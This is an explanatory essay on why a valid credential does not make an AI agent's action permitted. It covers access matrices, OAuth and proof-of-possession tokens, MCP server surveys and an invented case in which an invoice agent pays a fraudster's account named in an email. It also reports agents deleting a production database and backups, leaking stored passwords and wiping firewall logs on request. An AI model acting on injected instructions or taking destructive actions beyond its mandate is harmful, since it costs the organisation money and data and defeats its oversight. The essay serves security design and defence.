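# Agent Identity and Authorization: Why a Valid Credential Does Not Establish Permission to Act

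## What is the difference between knowing who is asking and deciding whether to allow it?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as email, databases or payment services. The program around the model gives it descriptions of the available tools. The model writes a structured request for one of them, the program runs the request and returns the result, and the model uses that result to pick its next step. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can change things outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file or moving money. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a shared format through which agents find and call tools. The study counted 177,436 tools from November 2024 to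 February 2026, with a growing share that act on something.

Before responding to an agent's request, a system has to work out who sent it and decide whether to carry it out. Security engineers call the first step *authentication* and the second *authorization*. Authentication checks which principal a request comes from. A *principal* is a person, organisation or program that can be given permissions and in whose name requests can arrive. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called the principal the unit of accountability, which in practice means the name an auditor traces an action to. A *credential* is what a principal presents to support a claim of identity or access, such as a password or a token (a string of characters that software sends with its requests). A *policy* is the set of rules that an authorization decision follows.

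Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) separate authentication (knowing who is asking) from authorization (deciding whether to allow it) in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Their draft, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), invites comments on how agents should fit into existing identity systems. Under authentication, they ask what would count as strong authentication for an agent and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. Under authorization, they ask how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action. Asking this separately suggests that strong authentication alone does not establish that authority.

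### The two checks as functions

The difference is easiest to see from what goes into each check and what comes out.

```
authenticate(credential) → principal
authorize(principal, action, resource, circumstances) → allow or deny
```

Authentication checks the credential a requester presents and returns the requester's name, or an error if the credential is forged or expired. Authorization decides whether to allow the request based on that name and three other inputs: the action requested, the target of that action, and any other relevant context, such as the time of day or the total already paid this week.

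Identity alone cannot determine authorization under a policy that allows a principal one request and denies it another. If it could, some function *g* would give authorize(*p*, *a*, *r*, *c*) = *g*(*p*) for every action *a*, resource *r* and set of circumstances *c*. But *g* would then have to return both "allow" and "deny" for the same principal *p*, which no function can do. Identity is enough only when each principal can do either everything or nothing, as with a shared folder that has one password, where the login is the whole decision.

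An example in Lampson's *Protection* (1971) shows that reliably identifying a sender does not settle whether to allow its request. Programs in the example communicate only by messages, and the system stamps each message with the sender's number, which the sender cannot alter. If program 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45, 9. Lampson then asks the reader to write a grading program that gives each student's program at most three tries at a correct answer. The fourth try carries the same sender number as the first three, but the grading program must respond to it differently, based only on the count of earlier tries.

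Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, write the same thing as a non-implication:

AuthN(A) ⇏ AuthZ(A, α, res, c, P)

Verifying that agent A is who it claims to be does not establish that A may take action α on resource *res* in context *c* under policy P. One formulation of this decision uses more detailed inputs. It divides an action into a tool, an operation and the operation's arguments, so authorizing "submit a payment" is different from authorizing "submit a payment of €4,800 to this account". Each request also identifies the applicable policy version and includes a time and a single-use number. The number is included so that approval of one payment does not also cover a resent copy of the same request. Under this formulation, a user who delegates authority over a broad class of operations to an agent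 has not thereby approved each operation in the class.

The same logic applies to all software, but knowing an agent's identity is less help in predicting what it will request. An ordinary payroll program runs the same code every month, so an administrator who knows which program is calling can make a fair guess at what it will request. An agent's next request depends on what the model has just read. *AI Identity* (2026) describes current mechanisms as authenticating the container of an identity, such as a token or a certificate, and not its content, meaning the model, its standing instructions or the intent behind its next tool call. A hostile instruction in a document, a tool call that the model made up, or a change in behaviour between model versions can each produce a request outside the agent's mandate while the credential remains valid. The paper counts this as a gap in the mechanisms,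 which is slightly unfair because authentication was never meant to predict the next request, but it is right that requests still need to be authorized after the login succeeds.

Surapani and colleagues point out that the user who asked for the task, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be separate parties. A valid credential identifies at most some of them.

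### The access matrix

Lampson also supplied the standard picture of an authorization policy, which is a table with a row for each party that can request access and a column for each thing that needs protection. The cell where row *i* meets column *j* holds the access attributes, such as "read" or "write", that *i* has for *j*. Lampson's rows stand for "domains", the contexts in which programs run with particular powers, but here they can stand for principals.

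Take an invented company in which Nia, an accounts clerk, uses an AI agent to pay invoices.

| | Invoice folder | Supplier records | Payment service |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nia** | read, write | read | submit, up to €5,000 |
| **Invoice agent** | read | read | submit, up to €5,000 |
| **Finance manager** | read | read, write | submit, any amount |

To answer a request, the system uses authentication to find the requester's row, then checks whether the cell in the resource's column contains the requested action. The invoice agent is allowed to read a supplier's record but not to change it, even though it proves its identity equally well for both requests.

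The plain table can't express the €5,000 limit, because the limit depends on a detail of the request as well as on who wants to do what. Lampson allowed for such rules by letting the owner of an object attach a procedure to it instead of a fixed list. The procedure receives the requester's unforgeable name, checks any records it keeps, and determines what access to give. Most current policies are of this more general kind, but the table is still a good way to think about them.

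Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles for protection systems, two of which bear directly on the table. *Least privilege* governs what goes in the cells. Every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The invoice agent has to look up suppliers but not edit them, so it gets only "read". This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves investigators with fewer programs to check when someone misuses a privilege. *Complete mediation* requires the system to consult the table on every access to every object, including during start-up and maintenance. The system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, so authentication is necessary for complete mediation but not sufficient. The principle should also make designers wary of reusing an earlier answer to save time, since the requester's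 authority may have changed. Least privilege is the harder of the two to apply to agents. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish it when the actions an agent will need are not fully predictable at deployment, and they leave the question open.

### Configured permission and granted permission

The word "authorize" has two senses. In Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, to authorize is to grant a principal access, which somebody does ahead of time. Surapani and colleagues use "authorization" for determining whether a requested action is allowed, which software does when the request comes in. The software can check a request only against the rules it has, and those rules may not match what anyone decided. *Configured permission* is what a system's rules will let a principal do, and *granted permission* is what someone entitled to decide has in fact allowed.

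In Lampson's model, a domain with "owner" access to an object can add any attributes to that object's column of the access matrix, and the system attaches no significance to any of them except "owner". An entry the owner made by mistake therefore works as well as one the owner intended.

This leaves two gaps between a valid credential and permission to act. The first is between identity and configured permission. The system has identified the requester, but its rules don't allow the request. Computers routinely handle this case by returning an error message. The second is between configured and granted permission. The rules allow the request, but nobody entitled to decide has approved it. No error message appears because the request has satisfied the rules.

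Configured permission can also fall short of granted permission. Suppose the finance manager tells Nia that the agent can pay one bill of €6,200 this week, but nobody raises the limit. The payment service refuses the payment, Nia complains, and an administrator corrects the limit. People rarely complain about a rule that is too permissive. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that a mistake that withholds permission comes to light quickly, while one that gives too much may go unnoticed in normal use. This is a reason to expect configured permission to exceed granted permission more often than it falls short, and for longer.

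NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, lists broad role-based entitlements among the old, persistent problems of access management, caused partly by access rights that slowly accumulate. The post predicts that agents will make this worse. An agent with loose instructions and broad access may try several ways to reach its goal, use tools or data that nobody expected it to use, and delete a whole dataset in the process. The prediction is based on experience with earlier systems, and the post gives no figures on how often this happens. The mechanism is still plausible, because an agent searching for ways to finish a task is more likely to find excess permissions that a human clerk might leave unused for years.

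Stronger cryptography does not ensure that configured permission matches granted permission. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández want an agent to attach to each request a proof that the request satisfies the policy. Their partial prototype uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. Such a scheme could give a payment service good evidence of configured permission, better than a bare token does. But the proof shows only that the request fits the policy as written. If the policy is too broad, the proof will be just as valid for a payment that nobody allowed.

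In October 2026 NIST published ten design tenets for agent identity systems. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, one of them is to keep what an agent is permitted to do separate from what it decides to try. This is sound advice, because a model that can rewrite its own rules is not effectively limited by them. This separation protects the configured permissions from the agent, but somebody still has to make them match what people have decided. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet.

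### The €4,800 payment

Nia asks the agent to pay this week's approved invoices of up to €5,000 each. One of them, for €4,800, is from a supplier whose bank account is already in the company's records. Then an email arrives, apparently from the supplier, giving a new bank account. The agent reads it while gathering the paperwork and submits the €4,800 payment to the new account. The payment service accepts the payment because the agent's token is valid and its row allows it to submit payments of up to €5,000.

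| Fact | Identity | Configured permission | Granted permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token is valid and belongs to the invoice agent | met | – | – |
| The agent may submit payments, and €4,800 is under the limit | – | met | – |
| The invoice is on this week's approved list | – | no rule about it | met, as to paying this invoice |
| The money goes to an account that appears only in the email | – | no rule about it | **not met** |

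The payment service applied its policy as written. The request included the account number, but the policy checked only the amount, so it would treat two €4,800 payments to different accounts the same way. A stronger login would not have helped, because the request had already passed the identity check. A lower limit would have reduced the loss, or blocked this payment along with many legitimate ones.

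Nia's instruction to pay the supplier's invoice did not authorize payment to the new account. The instruction didn't say which account to use, but the company had approved the invoice with one account on file, and Nia had not seen the email. Only the email's sender chose the new account, and the sender has no say over where the company's money goes. By acting on the email, the agent used its own authority on behalf of someone who had none, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem.

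The answer also doesn't depend on whether the email was a fraud. Even if the supplier really had changed banks and the €4,800 had reached the right company, the last row of the table would still read "not met". That row would change only if someone entitled to accept a new account had accepted it before the agent paid.

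## What does each kind of credential prove?

The payment service accepted the €4,800 request after checking the invoice agent's token. What such a check proves depends on the kind of credential. Some kinds prove only that the sender has a particular string, while others prove that the sender controls a secret key or is a particular running program. These differences matter a lot when someone steals a credential, but much less when an agent uses its own credential for something nobody approved.

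### API keys and bearer tokens

An API key is a long random string that a service gives to a customer, whose software sends it with every request. A valid key proves only that the sender has that string. The service can't tell which of the customer's programs sent the request, or whether the sender is the customer, because anyone can copy a key and, as *AI Identity* points out, nothing distinguishes the copies. A thief can do everything the key allows until someone notices and replaces it, which may take a while because many keys have no expiry date.

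When several agents share a key, the service can't tell them apart, even if nobody has stolen the key. *AI Identity* cites a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treated agents as principals in their own right. If Nia's company had one key for the invoice agent and a travel-booking agent, they would share a row of the access matrix, and that row would have to allow everything either agent needed.

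*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a *bearer token* as one that works equally well for any party that has it. An API key also fits this definition, but the standard mainly covers tokens from OAuth, a widely used protocol for giving software limited access to an account. Under OAuth, an *authorization server* issues tokens that other services accept. A service that receives a valid token can conclude that an authorization server it trusts issued the token and that the token has not expired, but not that the sender is the program the token was meant for.

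A thief usually gains less from an OAuth token than from an API key, because the token tends to expire sooner (the example in the standard lasts an hour) and may allow only some kinds of action. Within those limits, the thief can do whatever the agent could. Jones and Hardt therefore require encrypted connections and discourage developers from putting tokens in web addresses, which often end up in server logs.

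### Tokens that also need a key

Two later standards make a stolen token useless by itself. In both, the client (the program using the token) has a key pair: a private key it keeps secret and a public key it can share. Only the private key can produce a signature, but anyone with the public key can check it.

The first standard is DPoP, which Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) set out in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. When the authorization server issues a token, it ties the token to the client's public key. The client then signs a short proof for every request. The proof includes the request's type and web address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The receiving service checks the signature, confirms that the key is the one tied to the token, and checks that the address and request type match the request it received. A thief who has copied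 only the token can't produce a valid proof.

The service can conclude that someone with access to the private key signed the proof, but it may have been signed well before the request was sent. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who signs proofs with future dates on a bank computer, then copies them to another machine to use later without going through the bank's audit controls. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to contain an unpredictable value that the service recently supplied. Malicious code running inside the client is harder to stop because it can sign new proofs for as long as the client is online, even if it can't copy the private key.

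The standard states that a proof of possession is not an access control mechanism by itself. The proof also leaves out the message body, where a payment request would normally put the amount and account number. The invoice agent's proof would therefore be equally valid whether the €4,800 was going to the supplier's account on file or to the one in the email. Fett and colleagues left out the body to keep DPoP simple, and they rely on the encrypted connection to prevent tampering in transit. Signing the body would not have helped Nia's company, because nobody tampered with the request. The agent wrote the new account number itself and would have signed a body containing it.

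The second standard uses TLS, the encryption behind secure web connections. Normally only the server presents a certificate, a signed document linking a name to a public key. In *mutual TLS*, the client also presents one and proves that it has the matching private key. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* describes tokens that work only for the holder of that private key, so someone who steals a token also needs the key to use it.

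Mutual TLS identifies the system directly connected to the payment service, but that system may not be the agent. *AI Identity* notes that an agent's request often passes through several systems, such as a gateway that forwards requests to other services. The gateway can identify the agent from its certificate, but the payment service's connection identifies only the gateway.

### Workload certificates

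A key pair doesn't show which program should have the private key. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) addresses this for *workloads*, or individual running programs. Its companion software, SPIRE, inspects a program before giving it a credential, usually a certificate, that contains the workload's name. According to *AI Identity*, SPIRE can check the user account the program runs under, the cloud machine it runs on and a fingerprint of its packaged software. A rogue program on the same machine therefore can't get the invoice agent's certificate just by requesting it.

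When a sender presents such a certificate and proves that it has the key, the payment service can conclude that the sender is a program that passed the company's checks for the invoice agent. This is much better evidence of identity than a bearer token, but it is not evidence of permission, because the certificate contains a name and no information about payments.

A copied certificate is useless without its private key, but an attacker who gets the key or takes over the program can act as the workload until the certificate expires. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, tested how this affects tokens tied to a workload. Their experimental system rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, but it accepted a stolen token from an attacker who could also present the victim's workload identity. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells security software for agents, so their favourable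 results call for some caution, but they report the stolen-token result as a weakness in their own design.

The same paper checks nine standards and token designs against eight requirements for controlling agents, such as prompt revocation and a complete audit trail. DPoP and mutual TLS each met only the requirement they were designed to meet, which was to tie a credential to its holder.

### The invoice agent's token, field by field

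The invoice agent has an OAuth access token. OAuth originally did not specify a format for these tokens, and many vendors chose the JSON Web Token, a signed set of named fields. Bertocci's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* standardised which fields to include. A simplified version of the agent's token might contain the following.

```
{
  "iss": "company-login-service",
  "sub": "invoice-agent",
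  "client_id": "invoice-agent",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "iat": 1796374800,
  "exp": 1796378400,
  "jti": "7f3c19",
  "scope": "payments:write"
}
```

| Field | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (iss) | The company's login service issued the token, provided the signature is valid | Whether it should have |
| Subject (sub) | The token is about the invoice agent | Who asked the agent to act |
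| Client (client_id) | The login service issued the token to the invoice agent | Whether the invoice agent is the one sending it |
| Audience (aud) | The token is for the payment service, and other services must reject it | Which payments it is for |
| Issue time and expiry (iat, exp) | The token works for one hour | Whether anything has changed since the start of that hour |
| Token identifier (jti) | Which token this is | How many payments the agent has made with it |
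| Scope | The token is for submitting payments | The amount, the payee and the account |

The subject can also be a person. If Nia had approved the agent's access on a login page, the subject would normally be Nia and the client would be the agent. The payment service could then conclude that Nia had given the agent some access to payments, which it can't conclude from the token above. It still couldn't tell which payments she had in mind.

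Bertocci's standard requires the payment service to check the token's signature, issuer, audience and expiry. The service should then decide whether to allow the request, based on the scope and any other information it has, such as the €5,000 limit, which is in the service's own rules and not in the token. The standard does not specify how the service makes this decision.

The token has no field for the invoice, the supplier, the supplier's bank account or the reason for the payment. For an hour, the agent can use it to pay the account on file, the account in the email, or both, as long as each payment is within the service's own limits.

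The standard error messages have the same gap. Jones and Hardt define "invalid_token" for a token that has expired, been revoked or is otherwise invalid, and "insufficient_scope" for a request that needs more privileges than the token provides. They define no error for a request that a valid token covers but nobody approved.

### The model behind the token

*AI Identity* is inconsistent about whether credentials authenticate the model as well as the holder. In one passage, it says that no current mechanism authenticates the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the agent's instructions, or its next action. In another, it says that an agent's credential proves what model is running.

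The first passage is right about the credentials above. An API key or an ordinary OAuth token contains no information about a model. SPIRE's check of the packaged software doesn't cover the model either if the agent calls it on another company's servers, because the model isn't part of the package.

Engineers could narrow this part of the gap. *AI Identity* describes a proposal to put a fingerprint of the model's parameters in the agent's identity document, so that any change to the model would invalidate the identity. It also describes trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can give a remote system cryptographic evidence of the code they are running. A payment service could use such evidence to detect that someone had swapped the model.

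It still couldn't have detected anything wrong with the €4,800 payment, because the invoice agent had the same model, code and standing instructions before and after it read the email. Only the text it was working from had changed. That text changes with every task, so a credential that stopped working whenever the agent read something new would be useless.

### Credentials that are permissions

A token may seem to work like a theatre ticket, which entitles its holder to a seat without the usher needing to know who they are. If the invoice agent has such a token for submitting payments, it seems odd to say that its credential is valid but that it lacks permission.

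Some credentials do carry permission to act. A *capability* is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. In a system based on the access matrix, the service looks up the requester's row. In a capability system, each program holds the filled cells from its own row, so the service can act on a valid capability without looking up the program's name. Dantuluri and Sundi describe the principle as representing authority by unforgeable, narrowly scoped tokens that a holder can delegate. Capabilities also help with the confused deputy problem, and a holder can narrow some capability tokens before passing them on.

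OAuth, too, was designed for authorization. Jones and Hardt quote its definition of an access token as "a string representing an access authorization issued to the client". OAuth lets people give a program access without giving it their password. The program asks the *resource owner*, who controls the account or data, for permission. It exchanges the resulting grant for a token at the authorization server, then presents the token to the service. The service checks the token and fulfills the request if the token is valid. On this view, someone granted permission before the request arrived.

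An access token can be evidence that somebody granted permission, so credentials are not only about identity. For a service that does whatever a valid token covers, the token is the configured permission. But the token records an earlier grant. It doesn't show that the grant was proper, that it still stands, or that it covers the present use.

A grant may be improper because somebody tricked the resource owner into making it. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to do this on 119 servers that use OAuth. The servers offer tools to agents over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and all of them let new programs register automatically, without an administrator. They found flaws in how 96.6% of the servers handled registration.

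One such flaw is accepting any return address. An attacker registers a program with a return address they control, then sends the victim a link. When the victim logs in at the genuine site and approves the request, the site sends the resulting code to the attacker, who can exchange it for a token. The researchers confirmed the flaws without carrying any attack through to real user data, so the 96.6% figure reflects flaws, not thefts. Still, a token obtained this way would pass every check in the table above, even though the account's owner misunderstood what clicking "approve" would do.

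A permission that was properly granted may since have been withdrawn. Suppose the finance manager withdraws the invoice agent's permission at 9:15, but its token is good until 10:00. Jones and Hardt treat a revoked token as invalid, but the payment service needs some way to detect the revocation. A service can check a token in Bertocci's format without contacting the issuer, so it may keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. *AI Identity* points out that agents make this problem worse, because their tasks can run for hours or days without a new login. One remedy it describes is a protocol for issuers to notify services immediately when access should end. Shorter token lifetimes also help, but they require more frequent renewals.

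The invoice agent's token is weakest on coverage. Its scope, "payments:write", covers the payment to the new account only because it covers every payment. In *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell consider scopes too coarse for a permission such as transferring €45 to a particular merchant. Their standard adds a field called "authorization_details", which can include the amount, the payee's name and the account number. The authorization server uses these details to ask the user for consent. The server and the payment service then enforce what the user agreed to.

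The objection is most convincing for tokens like these. If the agent had obtained a token for €4,800 to the account on file before it opened the email, the payment service would have refused to send the money anywhere else. The timing matters because the agent requests the token and also proposes its details. An agent that had already read the email could request a token naming the new account. The authorization server might then ask Nia, who could notice the change or approve the request without noticing it. If no person were involved, the server would check the request against its policy for the agent, which might be no stricter than the policy that allowed the original payment.

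Either way, the token would accurately record what the authorization server approved, but it would not show whether Nia, or whoever wrote the policy, was entitled to accept a new bank account for a supplier. A valid credential can therefore amount to permission only if the decision behind it was good, and the payment service can't tell that from the credential.

### Servers that don't authenticate at all

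Many services that agents can use don't check credentials. Zhou and colleagues used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, to find 28,715 possible MCP servers. They sent each one the protocol's opening message and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. In a random sample of 100 of these, 99 were MCP servers.

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
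| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Anyone who can reach a server with no authentication can call its tools. Such a server also can't apply different rules to different principals, because it has no identity to match to a row of the access matrix. One of the unauthenticated servers was a customer-records system its owner had meant for internal use. Any visitor could search more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

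That server was unusual, since most of the unauthenticated servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. The 40.55% figure is good evidence that operators often leave authentication out, but it probably overstates how often this exposes anything valuable. It also counts a hobbyist's demo and a busy commercial service as one server each. MCP's history may partly explain why authentication is so often missing. The first version of the specification, from November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers, and OAuth became the required framework for authentication over the web only in March 2025.

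All 119 servers with OAuth that Zhou and colleagues tested had at least one flaw, and the total was 325. The researchers tested only servers that allowed automatic registration and had to leave out 316 because of strict company access controls, so the 119 were not a random sample of the 2,428 servers with OAuth. Better-protected servers were less likely to be tested, and the share with flaws among all OAuth servers could therefore be lower than 100%.

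## What does the comparison with employee access explain, and where does it break down?

Companies had to separate identity from permission long before they had AI agents, because an employee with a genuine badge or login can still do things nobody allowed. Some of their controls, such as locks, block a forbidden action and work on agents as well as on people. Others, such as the threat of a warning letter, leave the action possible and rely on the employee not to do it, which may not work with an agent.

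### Four cases from the workplace

A cleaner's badge opens the personnel office every evening so that the cleaner can clean it, but nobody has given the cleaner permission to read the files. If the filing cabinets are unlocked, the cleaner can read the files anyway, which is a gap between configured and granted permission. Locking the cabinets closes that gap. If the cleaner then tries a drawer, it stays shut even though the badge is still genuine, which is a gap between identity and configured permission. Many access controls work this way, by making the system refuse actions that nobody has permitted.

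Software can do the same by checking access to each record as well as at login. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes similar guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. If a person can't open a record through the normal application, an agent acting for that person shouldn't be able to retrieve it either. They put the check in the retrieval system, before the record reaches the model, because people can get a model to ignore its instructions.

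Spending limits and second signatures prevent different problems. If Nia submits a payment of €6,200, the payment service correctly identifies her but refuses the payment because her configured permission stops at €5,000. That limit would not stop her from sending €4,800 to the wrong account. A second signature might, because another person checks whether the payment is right. Saltzer and Schroeder included this idea among their design principles as *separation of privilege*. They explain that when two people hold separate keys to a lock, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it.

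Requiring two signatures only works if the signers can make mistakes independently. Suppose each would miss one in ten fraudulent bank account changes. If their mistakes are independent, they will both miss the same change one time in a hundred. If the finance manager signs whatever Nia has signed, the company still misses one in ten.

The third case is real. In 2018 it emerged that dozens of employees at the Haga Hospital in The Hague had opened a well-known Dutch patient's medical record without needing it for care. The records system let them in, so the whole problem was that configured permission was wider than granted permission. A hospital could limit each record to the staff treating that patient, but those staff change from shift to shift, and wrongly refusing access can do harm in an emergency. Hospitals therefore often leave access fairly wide and log who opens what, although a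 log is a poor deterrent if staff don't expect anyone to read it. Haga gave the employees formal warnings. In 2019 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the hospital €460,000, partly because it had not checked its access logs regularly enough.

Finally, suppose someone moves from accounting to marketing and can still use the payment service. The company's permission ended with the old job, but nobody updated the rules, so configured permission again differs from granted permission. Companies usually address this by having a job change in the personnel system trigger a change in the person's access, and they use expiry dates and regular reviews to catch what that process misses.

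Booth and colleagues are considering a similar approach for agents, using SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) recommends that every agent have a named owner, that temporary agents expire automatically and that continued access for long-lived agents be justified regularly. It also calls for permissions that a company can revoke immediately instead of at a quarterly review. Speed matters because an agent in effect changes jobs whenever it finishes a task. The invoice agent, for example, does not need access to the company's money between weekly payments.

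### Sharing a login

These controls assume that each account belongs to one person. If a colleague borrows Nia's password, the payment service records everything the colleague does under Nia's name. An auditor who finds a suspicious payment can narrow down who made it to two people, but each can blame the other. The company has lost *non-repudiation*, the assurance that whoever did something can't credibly deny it. Nia also can't lend just part of her access, so the colleague can do everything Nia can until she changes the password.

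In its August 2026 post, NIST warned that people now commonly give agents both their personal and work logins. It was most concerned about fields that depend on non-repudiation, such as financial transactions and the sharing of health information. Even if the user never hands over a password, an agent installed on a laptop may run under the user's own account, so it can act as the user and reach whatever the user can.

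FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an October 2026 commentary, describes the resulting problem for investigators. The log may show that an employee's account opened a system, but not whether the employee did it, the agent did it on the employee's behalf, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task.

If Nia had given the invoice agent her own login, the log would show Nia sending €4,800 to an account she had never seen. The agent would also have gained every permission in her row of the access matrix, including the right to change files in the invoice folder, which its own row doesn't include.

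A password may also be less safe with an agent than with a colleague. Researchers at the identity software company Okta spent several months attacking agents built on the open-source platform OpenClaw. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* describes a test in which they asked an agent to fill in a form for a fictitious business, and it entered all its stored passwords and keys in a visible field. In another test, an agent refused to put a token in a chat but was willing to post a screenshot of it. These are individual incidents reported by a company that sells a remedy, so they show what can happen but not how often.

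NIST considers consumers a harder problem than employees. A bank has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer, especially if the agent has the customer's password. The standards body FIDO is looking at ways to give agents credentials tied to their users, but the work is at an early stage. NIST expects password sharing to continue until the secure alternative is also easy. This is plausible, since colleagues also share passwords for convenience.

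### Separate identities and narrow privileges

NIST advises giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and tying these to the user or system that operates the agent. This link is important because a log entry that lists only the invoice agent doesn't show who asked it to act. NIST also recommends narrow, short-lived tokens, and notes that many organisations give short-lived agents credentials that outlast them.

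Six cybersecurity agencies gave similar advice in May 2026. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, tells developers to build each agent as a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates. It says organisations should keep a registry of their agents, regularly check it against the agents actually running, and refuse access to any that are not listed. It also calls for least privilege and for preventing agents from changing their own permissions.

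The agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Nia's company probably doesn't follow that advice, since it lets an agent send payments of up to €5,000 without anyone reviewing them.

A separate identity lets a company establish which agent acted, but not who was directing it. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and approves payments through it. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action, so the company takes longer to detect the attack.

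NIST has not yet turned its advice into a tested design. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) began with the February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues and took comments until 2 April. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, put the number of formal responses at over 600. Those comments fed into both the August post and the ten tenets of October. According to FedScoop, the centre also outlined a demonstration in September that would identify and authorize agents in software development. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, announces a summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which, as Biometric Update explains, federal agencies must now use for AI under an executive order of September 2026.)

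The final product will be a practice guide with example systems that the centre has built in its laboratory from commercially available technology. The first phase covers agents inside organisations, where a company has more control over the agents and the systems they use, and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. The guide should therefore help with something like the invoice agent, but not with a supplier's agent that sends it messages.

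NIST also ran a separate consultation on agent security. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a consensus among respondents that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. One respondent, the telecoms company Ericsson, described agents as "new insiders".

### Agents as insiders

An *insider* is someone who already has legitimate access to an organisation's systems. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also argued that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might err or be compromised, The Next Web reported in *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

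A company can take this advice without deciding whether its agents have bad intentions. *Systems of trust* (2026), an article by the consultancy Cognizant that builds on Nadella's argument, points out that companies run insider-risk programmes because anyone with access and autonomy can cause harm, not because they presume their employees are hostile. The €4,800 payment fits this description because the agent had access to the payment service, chose its own next step, and acted on a misleading email.

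A login check won't catch a compromised agent, just as it won't catch an employee who has taken a bribe. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker can use a compromised agent's legitimate access to copy data or disable defences while the agent appears to function normally.

But companies designed their insider controls for people. The six agencies caution that governance mechanisms for human actors don't always work for agents, and there are several reasons to expect problems.

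### Where the comparison breaks down

Employees understand many limits that nobody has written down. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs software patches has write access across a company's file systems. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. A human technician would probably wonder why someone wanted the logs deleted.

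IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports a similar incident at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses. In May 2026, an agent doing routine work found mismatched credentials and wiped the company's entire production database and backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. Many companies give a few senior engineers that kind of access and rely on them to stop and think before using it.

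US agencies now include breaches of unwritten rules in their definition of an incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes practices that NIST and two security agencies published in October 2026 for organisations that train or test agents. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise "explicit or implicit" policies or controls. This is a sensible way to classify incidents, but software can't enforce a policy that nobody has written down. The definition also excludes actions that an attacker instructed, so the €4,800 payment would probably not count if the email was an attack.

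Employees can be deceived too. Fraudsters sent clerks false changes of bank details long before agents existed, and some clerks paid. But a fraudster has to convince a clerk that the story is true, whereas with an agent it may be enough to place an instruction in something the agent reads.

Sanctions are a clearer difference. The staff at Haga had jobs and reputations to protect, so a warning gave them and their colleagues a reason to leave the next celebrity's record alone. An agent has no career to lose, and although a company can prevent further harm by switching it off or replacing the model, there is little reason to expect that threat to restrain an agent as the threat of dismissal restrains a nurse. Sanctions can still influence the people who deploy agents, and the six agencies want organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly. Being responsible gives someone a reason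 to set permissions carefully, but that person usually won't be watching when the agent acts.

A per-payment limit does less to restrict total spending when payments can be submitted faster. Suppose Nia needs five minutes to submit a payment and the agent needs two seconds. Both have a limit of €5,000 per payment and no limit on the total.

| | Payments per hour | Most that could leave in an hour |
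|---|---|---|
| Nia | 12 | €60,000 |
| One agent | 1,800 | €9,000,000 |
| Ten copies of the agent | 18,000 | €90,000,000 |

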